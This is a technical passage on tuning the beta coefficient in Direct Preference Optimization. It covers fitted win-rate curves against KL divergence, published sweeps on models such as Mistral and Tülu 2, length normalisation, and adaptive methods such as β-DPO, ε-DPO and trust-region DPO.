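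A simple case shows why the formula uses $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\varsigma$, and the policy is the exact optimum for those rewards. Reweighting a normal distribution by $e^{r/\beta}$ raises its mean by $\varsigma^2/\beta$ and gives a KL divergence of $\varsigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. With a perfect reward, the gain is therefore $\varsigma\sqrt{2}\,d$, which is linear in $d$. In the fitted formula, the term $-b \log d$ makes each further unit of distance add less reward, as expected if the proxy becomes less accurate away from the reference.

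To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

$$R'(d) = a - b - b \log d = 0 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad d^* = e^{a/b - 1}.$$

The second derivative, $-b/d$, is negative, so this is a maximum, and the gain there is $b\,d^*$. Writing $x = d/d^*$ removes both constants:

$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^*)} = x\,(1 - \log x).$$

Every hump of this kind therefore has the same shape once we divide distance and gain by their values at the peak. The gain falls back to zero at $x = e$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

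The formula fits the win rates with half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fits about as well as the formula. These comparisons support using the square root of the KL divergence but give little reason to prefer the logarithm. The choice between the formula and a quadratic in $d$ matters beyond the peak, as the following table shows. The quadratic in the table also starts at zero, and its relative gain is $x(2 - x)$.

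| KL relative to the peak | Share of maximum gain, fitted formula | Share of maximum gain, quadratic in $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| One half | 95% | 91% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

On both curves, a moderate error in the KL budget near the peak reduces the gain only slightly. At four times the best KL divergence, more than half the gain remains on one curve and none on the other. Neither curve is reliable outside the range of the runs used to fit it.

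The table also suggests that setting beta too low is worse than setting it too high by the same factor. In the normal example, $d$ is proportional to $1/\beta$, so halving beta multiplies the KL divergence by four and doubling it divides the KL by four. The fitted formula then implies that halving the best beta loses 39% of the gain, while doubling it loses 15%. Real DPO runs don't follow this proportionality exactly, but other sweeps show a similar asymmetry.

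### Other sweeps

The original DPO paper of 2023 compared several methods on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. It plotted reward against KL and found that DPO achieved more reward than reinforcement learning at the same KL, though the task had an unusually simple goal.

Zephyr and Tülu 2, two open chat models from late 2023, brought DPO into wide use, and both were trained with a beta of 0.1. But a reply to eengad in *Question*, a Hugging Face forum thread, gives 0.01 as the beta in a later configuration file for Zephyr. Differences between early runs were hard to interpret. Interconnects' *RLHF progress* noted that score differences of the size seen in the Zephyr team's grid search are often within the noise on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations.

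Hugging Face followed in 2024 with a more systematic comparison, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, which tested DPO, IPO and a third method, KTO, on two combinations of model and dataset. Hugging Face kept the learning rate fixed and tried beta values from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, plus 0.01 because it had found that such a small value could work well in some configurations. An evenly spaced grid is an inefficient way to search for beta, because going from 0.8 to 0.9 shrinks the fitted gaps by only about a tenth, while going from 0.1 to 0.01 makes them ten times as large.

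Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, searched the lower range of beta more closely. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, a fine-tuned Mistral and Tülu 2, on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 response pairs that GPT-4 had scored. They trained for three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The table gives the scores on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own and a statistical correction reduces the effect of the judge's preference for longer answers.

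| Beta | Mistral-7B | Tülu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | **10.46** |
| 0.01 | **16.25** | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

The best betas, 0.01 and 0.02, were five to ten times smaller than the customary 0.1, but halving them hurt both models. For the Mistral model, halving the best beta reduced the gain over the reference by 45%, while doubling it reduced the gain by 2%. For Tülu 2, halving it left the model worse than before DPO. A score near 15 on about 800 prompts has a sampling error of roughly 1.3 points if we treat each prompt as a simple win or loss, so the small differences mean little, but the collapse of Tülu 2 is too large to be noise.

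The Tülu 2 model degenerated at a beta of 0.005 even though it had learned the preferences better than at 0.1. It gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in 68% of validation pairs, compared with 46% at the higher beta. Liu and colleagues found that smaller betas produced extreme changes in the probabilities of a small group of tokens. The end-of-sequence token's probability fell the most, so answers grew longer, by about 75% on average for the Mistral model at its best beta. Beta scales a sum over the whole response, so it doesn't prevent a very large change at one token.

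Tuning beta can also reverse a comparison between methods. Zephyr, with its beta of 0.1, scored 13.42 in the same evaluation, while ORPO, which needs no reference model, scored 14.7. Liu and colleagues' own DPO run, with a beta of 0.01, scored 16.25. A claim that a new method outperforms DPO is therefore weak unless its proponents tuned DPO's beta as carefully as their own method.

Larger values sometimes work better, however. A developer who posts as BramVanroy had a model with high reward accuracy and low loss that sometimes produced only repeated random tokens. He searched over betas of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, along with two learning rates and four batch sizes, and judged 0.5 the best for his dataset. He thought the pairs were easy for the model, so with a small beta it quickly overfitted and moved far from its initial outputs. This is one practitioner's interpretation of one search, but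 it agrees with the finding in *β-DPO* that the best beta depends on how informative the preference pairs are.

More recently, Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on Anthropic's dialogues at betas of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. They used PairRM, a small preference model, to compare the results with the chosen responses in the test data. They plotted win rate against KL divergence because a method can raise its win rate merely by moving further from the reference model, which a table of best scores would not show. Kruzhilov's 2026 runs extend the range of betas down to 0.0005. All these sweeps use models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer, so they give little direct evidence about the best beta for a much larger model.

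### When the reference is a different model

In all the runs so far, training started from the reference model. Liu and colleagues also tried stronger models as references, and the best beta changed by a factor of 50 to 100. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, the Mistral model did best at a beta of 1.0, scoring 20.25. Tülu 2 also did best at 1.0 with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as its reference.

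This may be because the optimal gap, which DPO adds to the reference's log-odds for each pair, shrinks towards zero as beta grows. A very large beta therefore leaves the policy where it began if the reference is the starting model. If the reference is a better model, a large beta trains the policy to copy that model's log-odds on each pair, which may itself improve the policy. The results for Mistral are consistent with this explanation. Its score of 20.25 is close to the reference's 20.55, and even a beta of 10 gave 18.74.

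Copying a published beta works only if the reference model suits the policy. The Mistral model scored at most 15.37 with the Llama reference, lower than with its own starting point as the reference. Tülu 2 stayed below its original score with the Mistral reference, and its output degenerated at betas of 0.1 and below. Liu and colleagues suspect that a suitable reference must be similar to the trained model, for example in architecture or pretraining data, but they had no measure of similarity that would predict the outcome. A published beta is therefore of little use without the reference model that went with it.

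### Summed and length-normalised losses

The log-ratio $\log u$ of a response is a sum over its tokens, so it tends to grow with length. Some versions of DPO divide it by the number of tokens. Writing $|y|$ for the length of response $y$, the margin becomes

$$\beta_{\text{norm}} \left( \frac{\log u_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log u_l}{|y_l|} \right).$$

If both responses have $T$ tokens, this equals $(\beta_{\text{norm}}/T)\,h$, so the normalised loss for the pair equals the ordinary loss with a beta of $\beta_{\text{norm}}/T$.

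The recipe for Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, uses length-normalised DPO with a beta of 5. This is fifty times the 0.1 used for Tülu 2, but the two values are on different scales because the normalised loss divides each response's log-ratio by its length in tokens. When both responses have 300 tokens, a beta of 5 is equivalent to $5/300$, or about 0.017, in ordinary DPO, which is close to the best values in Liu and colleagues' sweep. The equivalent is 0.1 for responses of 50 tokens and 0.005 for responses of 1,000 tokens. Using 5 in an ordinary DPO loss would therefore hardly move the model, while using 0.1 in a normalised loss would be equivalent to an ordinary beta of about 0.0003 at 300 tokens.

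When the two responses differ in length, no single beta on the summed log-probabilities gives the same loss as length normalisation. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one 200. With $\beta_{\text{norm}} = 5$, the margin is $0.0125 \log u_w - 0.025 \log u_l$, so a change in the rejected response's log-probability affects it twice as much as an equal change in the chosen one's. Normalisation also weakens the link to the penalised objective. In the derivation of DPO, the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels because both responses share the same beta. With normalisation, each response has its own coefficient, $\beta_{\text{norm}}/|y|$, and the corresponding terms cancel only if the lengths are equal. Normalisation may still be a sensible way to stop long responses from dominating training, but its beta is no longer the coefficient on the KL penalty.

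Other changes to the loss shift the scale of the best beta just as much. When Liu and colleagues removed the reference model from the loss and used $\beta \log \pi_\theta$ as the reward, the best beta they found was 100 rather than 0.01.

### Does more data permit a larger budget?

A proxy fitted to more comparisons should stay accurate further from the reference, so a developer with more data could use a larger KL budget. Aouad and colleagues derived an upper bound on the gain in true reward that stops rising once the budget exceeds $\log(1 + 2pM)$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of admissible responses. They also constructed a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of the bound. These results suggest letting the budget grow like $\log(pM)$, since a smaller budget gives up some of the possible gain and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

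In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They fitted smaller proxy reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, to those labels, then optimised against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-$N$ draws $N$ responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, which corresponds to a KL divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$. Exponential tilting reweights a fixed pool of responses by the exponential of the proxy reward, which approximates the optimal policy $\pi^*$.

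The highest true reward each proxy could deliver grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. A fit of this form explained 97 to 99% of the variance with clean labels and about 95 to 96% when noise had reversed a third of them. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. The evidence for the exact form is weaker, because $\log M$ alone fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the results reflect a greater variety of prompts as well as more comparisons.

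These fits test the height of the peak more directly than its location, which is the subject of the advice about budgets. The largest $N$ was 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8 nats, whereas $\log M$ for the largest dataset is 12.6. The experiments therefore could not show what happens when the budget reaches $\log M$ for a dataset of that size, taking $p = 1$.

Only part of this theory carries over to DPO. The upper bound would also limit a DPO policy if its assumptions held, but one of them is that the reference contains no information about the rewards, which is doubtful when developers have fine-tuned the reference on preferred responses. The more encouraging result, that a policy can come close to the bound, does not carry over. Aouad and colleagues keep the proxy fixed while they vary the budget, whereas in DPO the proxy and the policy are the same network, so changing beta or the length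 of training changes both. Their two methods also choose only among responses that the reference has produced, while a DPO policy can shift probability to responses that the reference would almost never give. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with policy training to future work.

Even if the rule held for DPO, it would hardly affect the choice of beta. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the logarithm from 9.2 to 11.5, which allows 25% more KL and 12% more distance $d$. If $d$ is proportional to $1/\beta$, the best beta would fall from 0.1 to about 0.09. More data has a larger effect through the number of training steps. At the same batch size, one epoch on ten times as many pairs takes ten times as many steps, so the policy may move further even with beta unchanged.

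### Choosing a value

No formula yet predicts the best beta for a new model and dataset, so practitioners have to search for it. A published recipe with the same form of loss and kind of reference is a reasonable starting point. In the sweeps above, the best values for the ordinary summed loss with the starting model as reference range from 0.01 to 0.5. A roughly geometric grid, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, covers most of that range in four runs. The learning rate belongs in the same search because a run that fails at a small beta may succeed at a lower learning rate.

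It helps to record each run's KL divergence along with its win rate, because together they can show which side of the hump the run is on. The KL is easy to estimate by sampling responses from the policy and averaging their $\log u$. Dividing the fitted formula by $d$ gives $R/d = a - b \log d$, a straight line in $\log d$, so two runs are enough to fix $a$ and $b$. Suppose one run gains 10 points over the reference at a KL of 4 nats and another gains 12 points at 25 nats. Then $d$ is 2 and 5, $R/d$ is 5 and 2.4, and the line has $b = 2.84$ and $a = 6.97$. The peak is at $d^* = 4.29$, a KL of about 18 nats. The second run scores better but is already past the peak, so a smaller beta would probably make it worse. Real win rates are noisy, so a reliable estimate would need more than two runs.

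Noise also limits how finely anyone can tune beta. If two policies both win about half the time, distinguishing a difference of 3 percentage points from chance takes roughly 2,200 prompts for each, or somewhat fewer if both answer the same prompts. When the scores are too close to separate, the larger beta is the better choice, because in both the fitted formula and Liu and colleagues' results, quality falls faster when beta is too small than when it is too large. The training loss is a poor guide for this choice because it has little relation to the win rate.

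A cheaper way to explore nearby values uses a single trained model. If $\pi^*_\beta$ is the optimal policy at some beta, the optimal policy at $\beta/\lambda$ is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} \left( \frac{\pi^*_\beta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \right)^{\lambda},$$

because raising $e^{r/\beta}$ to the power $\lambda$ gives $e^{\lambda r/\beta}$. Lee and colleagues use an approximation of this result from earlier work, which mixes the scores that the two models give each next token, with weight $\lambda$ on the trained model and $1 - \lambda$ on the reference. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 imitates a doubled beta, and setting it to 2 imitates a halved one. The method assumes that the trained model really is the optimum for its beta, which DPO does not ensure. Values of $\lambda$ below 1 seem safer, because they move the model back towards the reference, while values above 1 amplify whatever errors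 it has learned. A practitioner can use the mixture to narrow the range and then confirm the choice with an actual training run.

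## Does it help to change beta during training or from pair to pair?

All the sweeps so far used one beta for every pair and every training step. Wu, Xie and colleagues argue in *β-DPO* that no single value suits a mixed dataset, because the best beta depends on how much the two responses in a pair differ.

One experiment compared two versions of Anthropic's set of about 170,000 dialogues. In the original pairs, the chosen and rejected responses are similar. The second version kept the chosen responses but replaced every rejected one with the output of a fine-tuned Pythia model, which widened the difference in quality. Pythia models were trained for one epoch on each version, and GPT-4 compared their responses with the chosen responses in the test data. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model and the original pairs, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33%. With the second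 version, a higher beta improved the win rate.

Wu and colleagues conclude that close pairs are informative and should have a low beta, while easy pairs are less informative and need a high beta to prevent overfitting. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the best beta differs between datasets. It compared whole runs, so it doesn't show that close pairs should have a lower beta than easy ones within the same run. The rejected responses in the second dataset also all come from one model, so a policy can distinguish them by that model's style, even if that style is unrelated to quality.

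The derivation of DPO gives only limited support for varying beta. Beta can differ from prompt to prompt, because the term $\beta(x) \log Z(x)$ still cancels between two responses to the same prompt. But the derivation doesn't imply that close pairs need a smaller beta. At a fixed beta, the optimal gap $h$ already grows with the log-odds of the preference. If beta depends on the policy's current state, training no longer minimises any fixed objective.

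### How β-DPO sets beta

β-DPO judges how easy a pair is by the policy's own margin, $M_i = \beta_0 h_i$, where $\beta_0$ is a base value, usually 0.1. All the pairs in a batch share one beta:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta_0 \big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar{M} - M_0)\big].$$

Here $\bar{M}$ is the batch's average margin, $M_0$ is the typical margin in recent batches, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Each training step works as follows:

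1. The program computes the margin of each of the 64 pairs in the batch.
2. It updates the typical margin to $0.9 M_0 + 0.1 \bar{M}$, and updates a running standard deviation $\sigma$ in the same way.
3. It keeps 80% of the pairs, which it draws at random with probabilities proportional to a normal density with mean $M_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Pairs with unusually high or low margins are the most likely to drop out.
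4. It computes $\beta_{\text{batch}}$ and takes an ordinary DPO step with it on the remaining pairs.

If the typical margin is 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, a batch with an average margin of 2.5 gets a beta of 0.13, and one with an average of 1 gets 0.04. Randomly drawn batches rarely differ that much. If the margins of single pairs have a standard deviation of 2, the average over 51 pairs has a standard deviation of only 0.28, and beta typically varies by about 17% around 0.1. A steady error of that size would reduce the gain by only 1 or 2%, according to the fitted formula for the hump in win rate. β-DPO also doesn't raise beta steadily as margins grow during training, because $M_0$ grows with them.

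### What a larger beta does to one pair

Wu and colleagues describe high betas as cautious and low ones as aggressive. This is true of the gap at which a pair settles, but not always of a single training step. The gradient that pushes up a pair's gap has the size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. Its derivative with respect to beta is

$$\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[1 - \beta h\,\sigma(\beta h)\big],$$

which is zero at a margin $\beta h$ of about 1.28. Above that margin, a slightly higher beta makes the update smaller. Below it, a higher beta makes the update larger.

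| Gap $h$ | Gradient size at beta 0.1 | Gradient size at beta 0.2 | Effect of doubling beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0119 | 0.0036 | falls by 70% |
| 5 | 0.0378 | 0.0538 | rises by 42% |
| −20 | 0.0881 | 0.1964 | more than doubles |

Doubling beta therefore slows further fitting of the first pair but speeds up fitting of the second. It has the greatest effect on the third pair, whose chosen response has become less likely relative to the rejected one since training began. If an annotator mislabelled that pair, a higher beta makes the policy learn the mistake faster.

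Kruzhilov notes that most DPO variants, including β-DPO, have this leading factor of beta in their gradients, so varying beta also varies the effective learning rate. He proposes a rescaled loss that removes the factor, making the gradient proportional to $\sigma(-\beta h)$. A higher beta then reduces the update for every pair with a positive gap $h$, as the usual description suggests.

### Separating filtering from beta

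β-DPO changes two things at once, the value of beta and the selection of pairs. Wu and colleagues tested them separately on Anthropic's dialogues. The table gives win rates in per cent for their smallest and largest models.

| Pythia model | DPO | Changing beta only | Filtering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 26.2 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 51.5 | 55.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |

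Filtering accounts for about three-quarters of the gain for the small model, while beta accounts for about two-thirds for the large one. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models can benefit from a better beta, while smaller ones need filtering more. But the 1.4-billion-parameter model doesn't fit a smooth trend, because changing beta alone raised its win rate by only 0.7 points, while changing beta and filtering together raised it by 5.9. Even with 1,000 test prompts, each win rate would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so beta's effect on the two smaller models is indistinguishable from zero.

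The results for the typical margin $M_0$ also raise doubts about the mechanism. When Wu and colleagues replaced the moving average with constants from 0 to 10, using the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rates ranged from about 53 to 57%, and a constant of 10 did almost as well as the moving average. With $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 1, where β-DPO usually did best, a constant of 10 makes beta positive only for batches whose average margin is above a threshold of 8.3 to 9, depending on $\alpha$. If such different rules give similar results, exactly how beta follows the margin can't matter much.

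On AlpacaEval 2, β-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 40.4 to 43.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 21.0 to 23.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Without the correction for length, the Mistral model's win rate fell from 21.6 to 20.4%. β-DPO used its filter in these tests. The baseline is also uncertain, because Lee and colleagues give ordinary DPO a score of 26.8% on Mistral in nominally the same set-up, which is higher than β-DPO's 23.6%. They took that score from the report on another method, SimPO.

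### One beta per pair

The argument for adapting beta to the data seems to support giving each pair its own beta. Wu and colleagues tried this by replacing the batch average margin with each pair's own margin, $M_i$. They mixed easily separated pairs with the original pairs in different proportions.

| Share of easily separated pairs | Fixed beta | Beta per pair | Beta per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
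| 10% | 50.17 | 49.18 | 57.68 |
| 40% | 29.15 | 16.82 | 34.92 |

Setting beta separately for each pair gave worse results than a fixed beta, and much worse results when 40% of the pairs were easy. Setting it for each batch beat a fixed beta at every proportion of easy pairs, with gains of 5.6 points at 20% and 3.3 points at 30%. Wu and colleagues present both adaptive methods as versions of β-DPO, which also filters the training data, so the gains over fixed beta probably include the effect of filtering. Comparing the two adaptive methods with each other is therefore a cleaner test of beta.

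Their explanation is that setting beta for each pair magnifies the influence of outliers, and they found that margins spread out more widely under this version. A more specific cause may be that the formula gives a negative beta to any pair whose margin is more than $1/\alpha$ below the typical one. With $\alpha$ at 0.6 and a standard deviation of 2 in the margins, about a fifth of pairs get a negative beta. This reverses the gradient, so training pushes the policy towards the rejected response, unless the program imposes a minimum that the formula lacks. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, criticises β-DPO for allowing negative betas even for whole batches, though averaging makes them much rarer there.

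Choosing beta for each pair did not help even with better estimates of the margin. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, and took the margins from separate reward models. With the stronger reward model, ordinary SimPO scored 53.7% on AlpacaEval 2. Choosing beta for each batch raised this to 54.9%, and choosing it for each pair lowered it to 49.1%.

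### ε-DPO

Lee and colleagues nevertheless set beta for each pair in their method, ε-DPO. They ask how the policy's preference for the chosen response would differ if training had used a slightly different beta. The two alternatives are

$$\beta^- = \frac{\beta}{1+\varepsilon} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \beta^+ = \frac{\beta}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The policy's log-odds of the chosen over the rejected response is $z$. If, compared with its value at $\beta$, $z$ would be higher at $\beta^-$ and lower at $\beta^+$, a lower beta separates the responses better, and the pair gets $\beta^-$ for this step. If the order is reversed, the pair gets $\beta^+$. Otherwise, its beta stays the same. After each step, the average of the betas in the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

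Training a model at each alternative beta would take far too much compute, so Lee and colleagues estimate the two policies by mixing next-token scores. The same mixture is used to explore nearby betas after training. It is $(1+\varepsilon) f_\theta - \varepsilon f_{\text{ref}}$ for $\beta^-$ and $(1-\varepsilon) f_\theta + \varepsilon f_{\text{ref}}$ for $\beta^+$. The DPO loss already requires both sets of scores, so the test needs no further passes through either model.

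The mixture comes from decoding-time realignment, a method for changing a model's effective beta while it generates text. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested the approximation on a summarisation model trained by reinforcement learning at a beta of 0.1, using mixtures to imitate betas from 0.2 down to 0.01. On 1,000 prompts, a language-model judge gave the imitations win rates close to those of models trained at the same betas, even at 0.01. In other examples, though, strong extrapolation produced incoherent text. ε-DPO changes beta by only about 1% at a time, so extrapolation should be a minor source of error. A larger source of error is that the current policy, especially early in training, isn't yet the optimum for its beta.

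Generating text from a mixture takes about twice the time and memory, since both models must run. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training one model to reproduce the mixture's predictions.

For small $\varepsilon$, ε-DPO's test has a simple form. Write $\lambda$ for the weight on the policy's scores, so that $\lambda = 1$ is the policy itself. Differentiating the log-odds of the mixture at that point gives

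$$\frac{dz}{d\lambda} = h - (K_w - K_l),$$

where $K_w$ adds up the KL divergences between the policy's and the reference's next-token predictions along the chosen response, and $K_l$ does the same for the rejected one. A positive result means a lower beta. When the two sums are about equal, the test depends only on the sign of $h$. A pair then gets a lower beta if the policy favours the chosen response more than the reference does, and a higher beta if it favours it less.

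Successful training makes $h$ positive for most pairs, so beta should tend to fall. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the betas of two pairs in the same batch differ by at most 2%, but the changes accumulate over many steps. If 60% of pairs get the lower beta and 40% the higher one at every step, beta falls from 0.01 to about 0.004 over 500 steps, roughly one pass over UltraFeedback. ε-DPO therefore acts mainly as a schedule for beta based on the training pairs, and varies beta only slightly between pairs. Lee and colleagues found that a larger $\varepsilon$ made both the KL divergence and the AlpacaEval 2 score rise faster during the epoch, although the score was lower at first.

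The table compares ε-DPO with other methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using prompts from UltraFeedback. One of them is TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult prompts. All scores are win rates in per cent.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| β-DPO | 43.4 | 38.2 | not reported |
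| TR-DPO, gradual updates | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, periodic updates | 42.8 | 47.2 | 32.4 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

On a Mistral model, ε-DPO raised the length-controlled score from 26.8 to 35.6%, but its Arena-Hard score of 17.2% was only 0.9 points above DPO's and below SimPO's 21.0%. Lee and colleagues tried four learning rates and three values of $\varepsilon$ for their own method but took the other methods' scores from earlier reports. They did not compare ε-DPO with a run whose beta falls along the same path regardless of the pairs, so it's unclear whether the monotonicity test helps or whether any similar decline in beta would work as well.

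### Why the two methods disagree

β-DPO raises beta when margins are large, and ε-DPO tends to lower it. Lee and colleagues confirmed the conflict on policies that they had trained with ordinary DPO. The pairs for which ε-DPO would raise beta had smaller average margins than those for which it would lower it.

Part of the conflict arises because beta affects both the gap that training aims for and the size of each update. Wu and colleagues focus on the target gap, which a low beta makes larger for a close pair. Lee and colleagues focus on the next update, because a high beta gives a larger gradient to a pair with a small or negative gap. Many pairs never reach their targets in one epoch, so the effect on the updates may matter more. If so, the low beta that β-DPO uses on close pairs slows learning on those pairs, although Wu and colleagues intend it to be aggressive.

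The size of the changes also matters. The version of β-DPO that sets beta for each pair can multiply beta several times over or reverse its sign, whereas ε-DPO changes a pair's beta by about 1%. The failure of that version therefore doesn't contradict ε-DPO's success, and ε-DPO's success doesn't prove that large differences between pairs would be safe in the opposite direction.

A low margin is also ambiguous, because both mislabelled pairs and correctly labelled but difficult ones can have it. Lee and colleagues give an example of a correctly labelled but difficult pair, in which a user asks how to make baguettes, the chosen answer describes a method, and the rejected one refers to a guide that it never provides. The chosen answer is clearly more useful, but the policy gives the pair a margin of −43.2. β-DPO would lower beta for this pair and so weaken the correction, while ε-DPO would raise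 beta.

Lee and colleagues' example for large margins is less convincing. A user asks about the singer Bessie Smith. The chosen answer mostly lists links, and the rejected one is a confused biography. They consider this close to a labelling error and object that β-DPO would amplify it by raising beta. But the pair's margin is 88, far above 1.28, so a higher beta would shrink its gradient, which is already negligible. It is also debatable whether the annotator was wrong to prefer links over a barely coherent biography.

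Evidence on the filter suggests the opposite. Wu and colleagues found that removing the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients from each batch worked better than removing those with the smallest gradients or some of each. In DPO, pairs with low or negative margins have large gradients, and Wu and colleagues suspect that many of these pairs have reversed labels. If they are right, ε-DPO increases the influence of some reversed labels. The better rule would then depend on how many low-margin pairs are mislabelled, which neither method measures.

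### Noisy labels and other sources of information

Label smoothing deals with doubtful labels without changing beta. It assumes that a fixed share of labels, say 10%, is wrong, and fits every pair as if only 90% of annotators had preferred the chosen response. The optimal gap is therefore finite even with a single judgement per pair, and at a beta of 0.1 it is 22 nats, the same as for a real 90% preference. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, offers a related loss called robust DPO, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of it with an error rate of 0.1. But using one error rate for the whole dataset does little to separate the bad pairs from the good ones. At a gap of −20, smoothing reduces the gradient only from 0.088 to 0.078.

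Other methods use information about each pair from outside the policy. Rho trains a reward model and uses its margin to weight each pair's DPO loss. The weights are meant to strengthen close preferences and weaken obvious ones. If a dataset contains judgements in both directions for a pair, the weights change the preference that DPO fits. For example, doubling a close pair's reward margin turns a 60% preference into a 69% target, which has the same effect on the gap as halving beta. If a pair has only one judgement, the optimal gap is infinite at any positive weight, and the weight affects only the speed of learning.

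Rho tested the method on TL;DR summaries with a 7-billion-parameter model. The method outperformed β-DPO by about 5% at ordinary sampling temperatures and by 11.3% when sampling was more random. Most of the gain came from strengthening the close pairs, while weakening the obvious ones mattered mainly when the model always chose its most likely next token. The method therefore seems to help more by extracting extra signal than by restraining the policy. It also requires a separate reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid.

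*SP^2DPO* (2026) instead fixes a beta for each pair before training, using a language model's analysis of how the responses differ in meaning. This beta doesn't depend on the policy, so it avoids the feedback loop in which margins and beta change each other. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) collects judgements about which of two preferences is stronger and requires a larger margin for the stronger one. These judgements give some indication of how much better the chosen response is, which a single label doesn't. However, the first version of the loss had unbounded margins, which made the gradients unstable and could make the loss explode.

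### Moving the reference model

A developer can also loosen the penalty by keeping beta fixed and updating the reference model during training. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) call this trust-region DPO, or TR-DPO, in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. In the periodic version, the current policy replaces the reference every $\tau$ steps. In the gradual version, the reference's parameters move a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the policy's after every step.

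Suppose training reaches the exact optimum before each periodic update of the reference policy. The first stage gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. The second stage uses that policy as its reference and gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{2r/\beta}$. After $n$ stages, the policy is the optimal one for a beta of $\beta/n$. If annotators prefer one response to another 90% of the time and beta is 0.5, each stage adds 4.39 nats to the log-probability gap between the two responses. Five stages add 22 nats, the same as a single run at a beta of 0.1.

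The two approaches differ in real training, which doesn't reach the optimum. Updating the reference resets every gap to zero, so each pair's gradient returns to its starting value of $\beta/2$. As margins grow, the gradient and curvature of the DPO loss approach zero, which Gorbatovski and colleagues think makes it hard to reverse a phase in which the probabilities of both responses fall. They hope the reset helps the policy escape from that phase.

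The gradual version takes this much further. The experiments usually set $\alpha$ to 0.6 or 0.8. If the policy moves at a steady rate, a reference with $\alpha$ at 0.6 trails it by only two-thirds of a step. The gaps that enter the loss therefore stay close to zero, and every pair contributes a gradient near $\beta/2$ throughout training. Beta then acts almost entirely as a learning rate, and the loss no longer ties the policy to its original reference.

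With a base version of Llama-3-8B, TR-DPO raised the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to over 27% with either periodic or gradual updates. Results with Pythia models were less consistent. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model on TL;DR, GPT-4 preferred TR-DPO with periodic updates on 49.4% of prompts and ordinary DPO on 41.0%. When the updates were gradual, it preferred DPO on 47.8% of prompts and TR-DPO on 40.0%.

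### Less decline or a higher peak?

A method may score higher on a benchmark because it reaches a better peak before the decline, so a higher score doesn't show that it prevents overoptimisation. Wu and colleagues report win rates for β-DPO without the KL divergence, so their results can't show whether it does. Lee and colleagues measure both. In their sweep with Gemma-2-2B, ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's. TR-DPO moved further from the original model than either and had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same KL. The sweep compares final models after one epoch, so it shows that ε-DPO gives a better trade-off between win rate and KL, but not what happens to it with much longer training.

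To examine the decline more directly, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model at several betas and had GPT-4 rate qualities such as coherence and helpfulness on 150 provocative prompts. DPO and TR-DPO scored about the same at low KL. As the KL grew, DPO's scores began to fall first, and TR-DPO's reached a higher peak. Lowering beta in ordinary DPO did not achieve the same result. Rafailov and colleagues had seen probability drift to responses absent from the training data in a toy problem. On the same problem, TR-DPO reduced the probabilities of those responses and raised that of the preferred response, on average over 100 runs.

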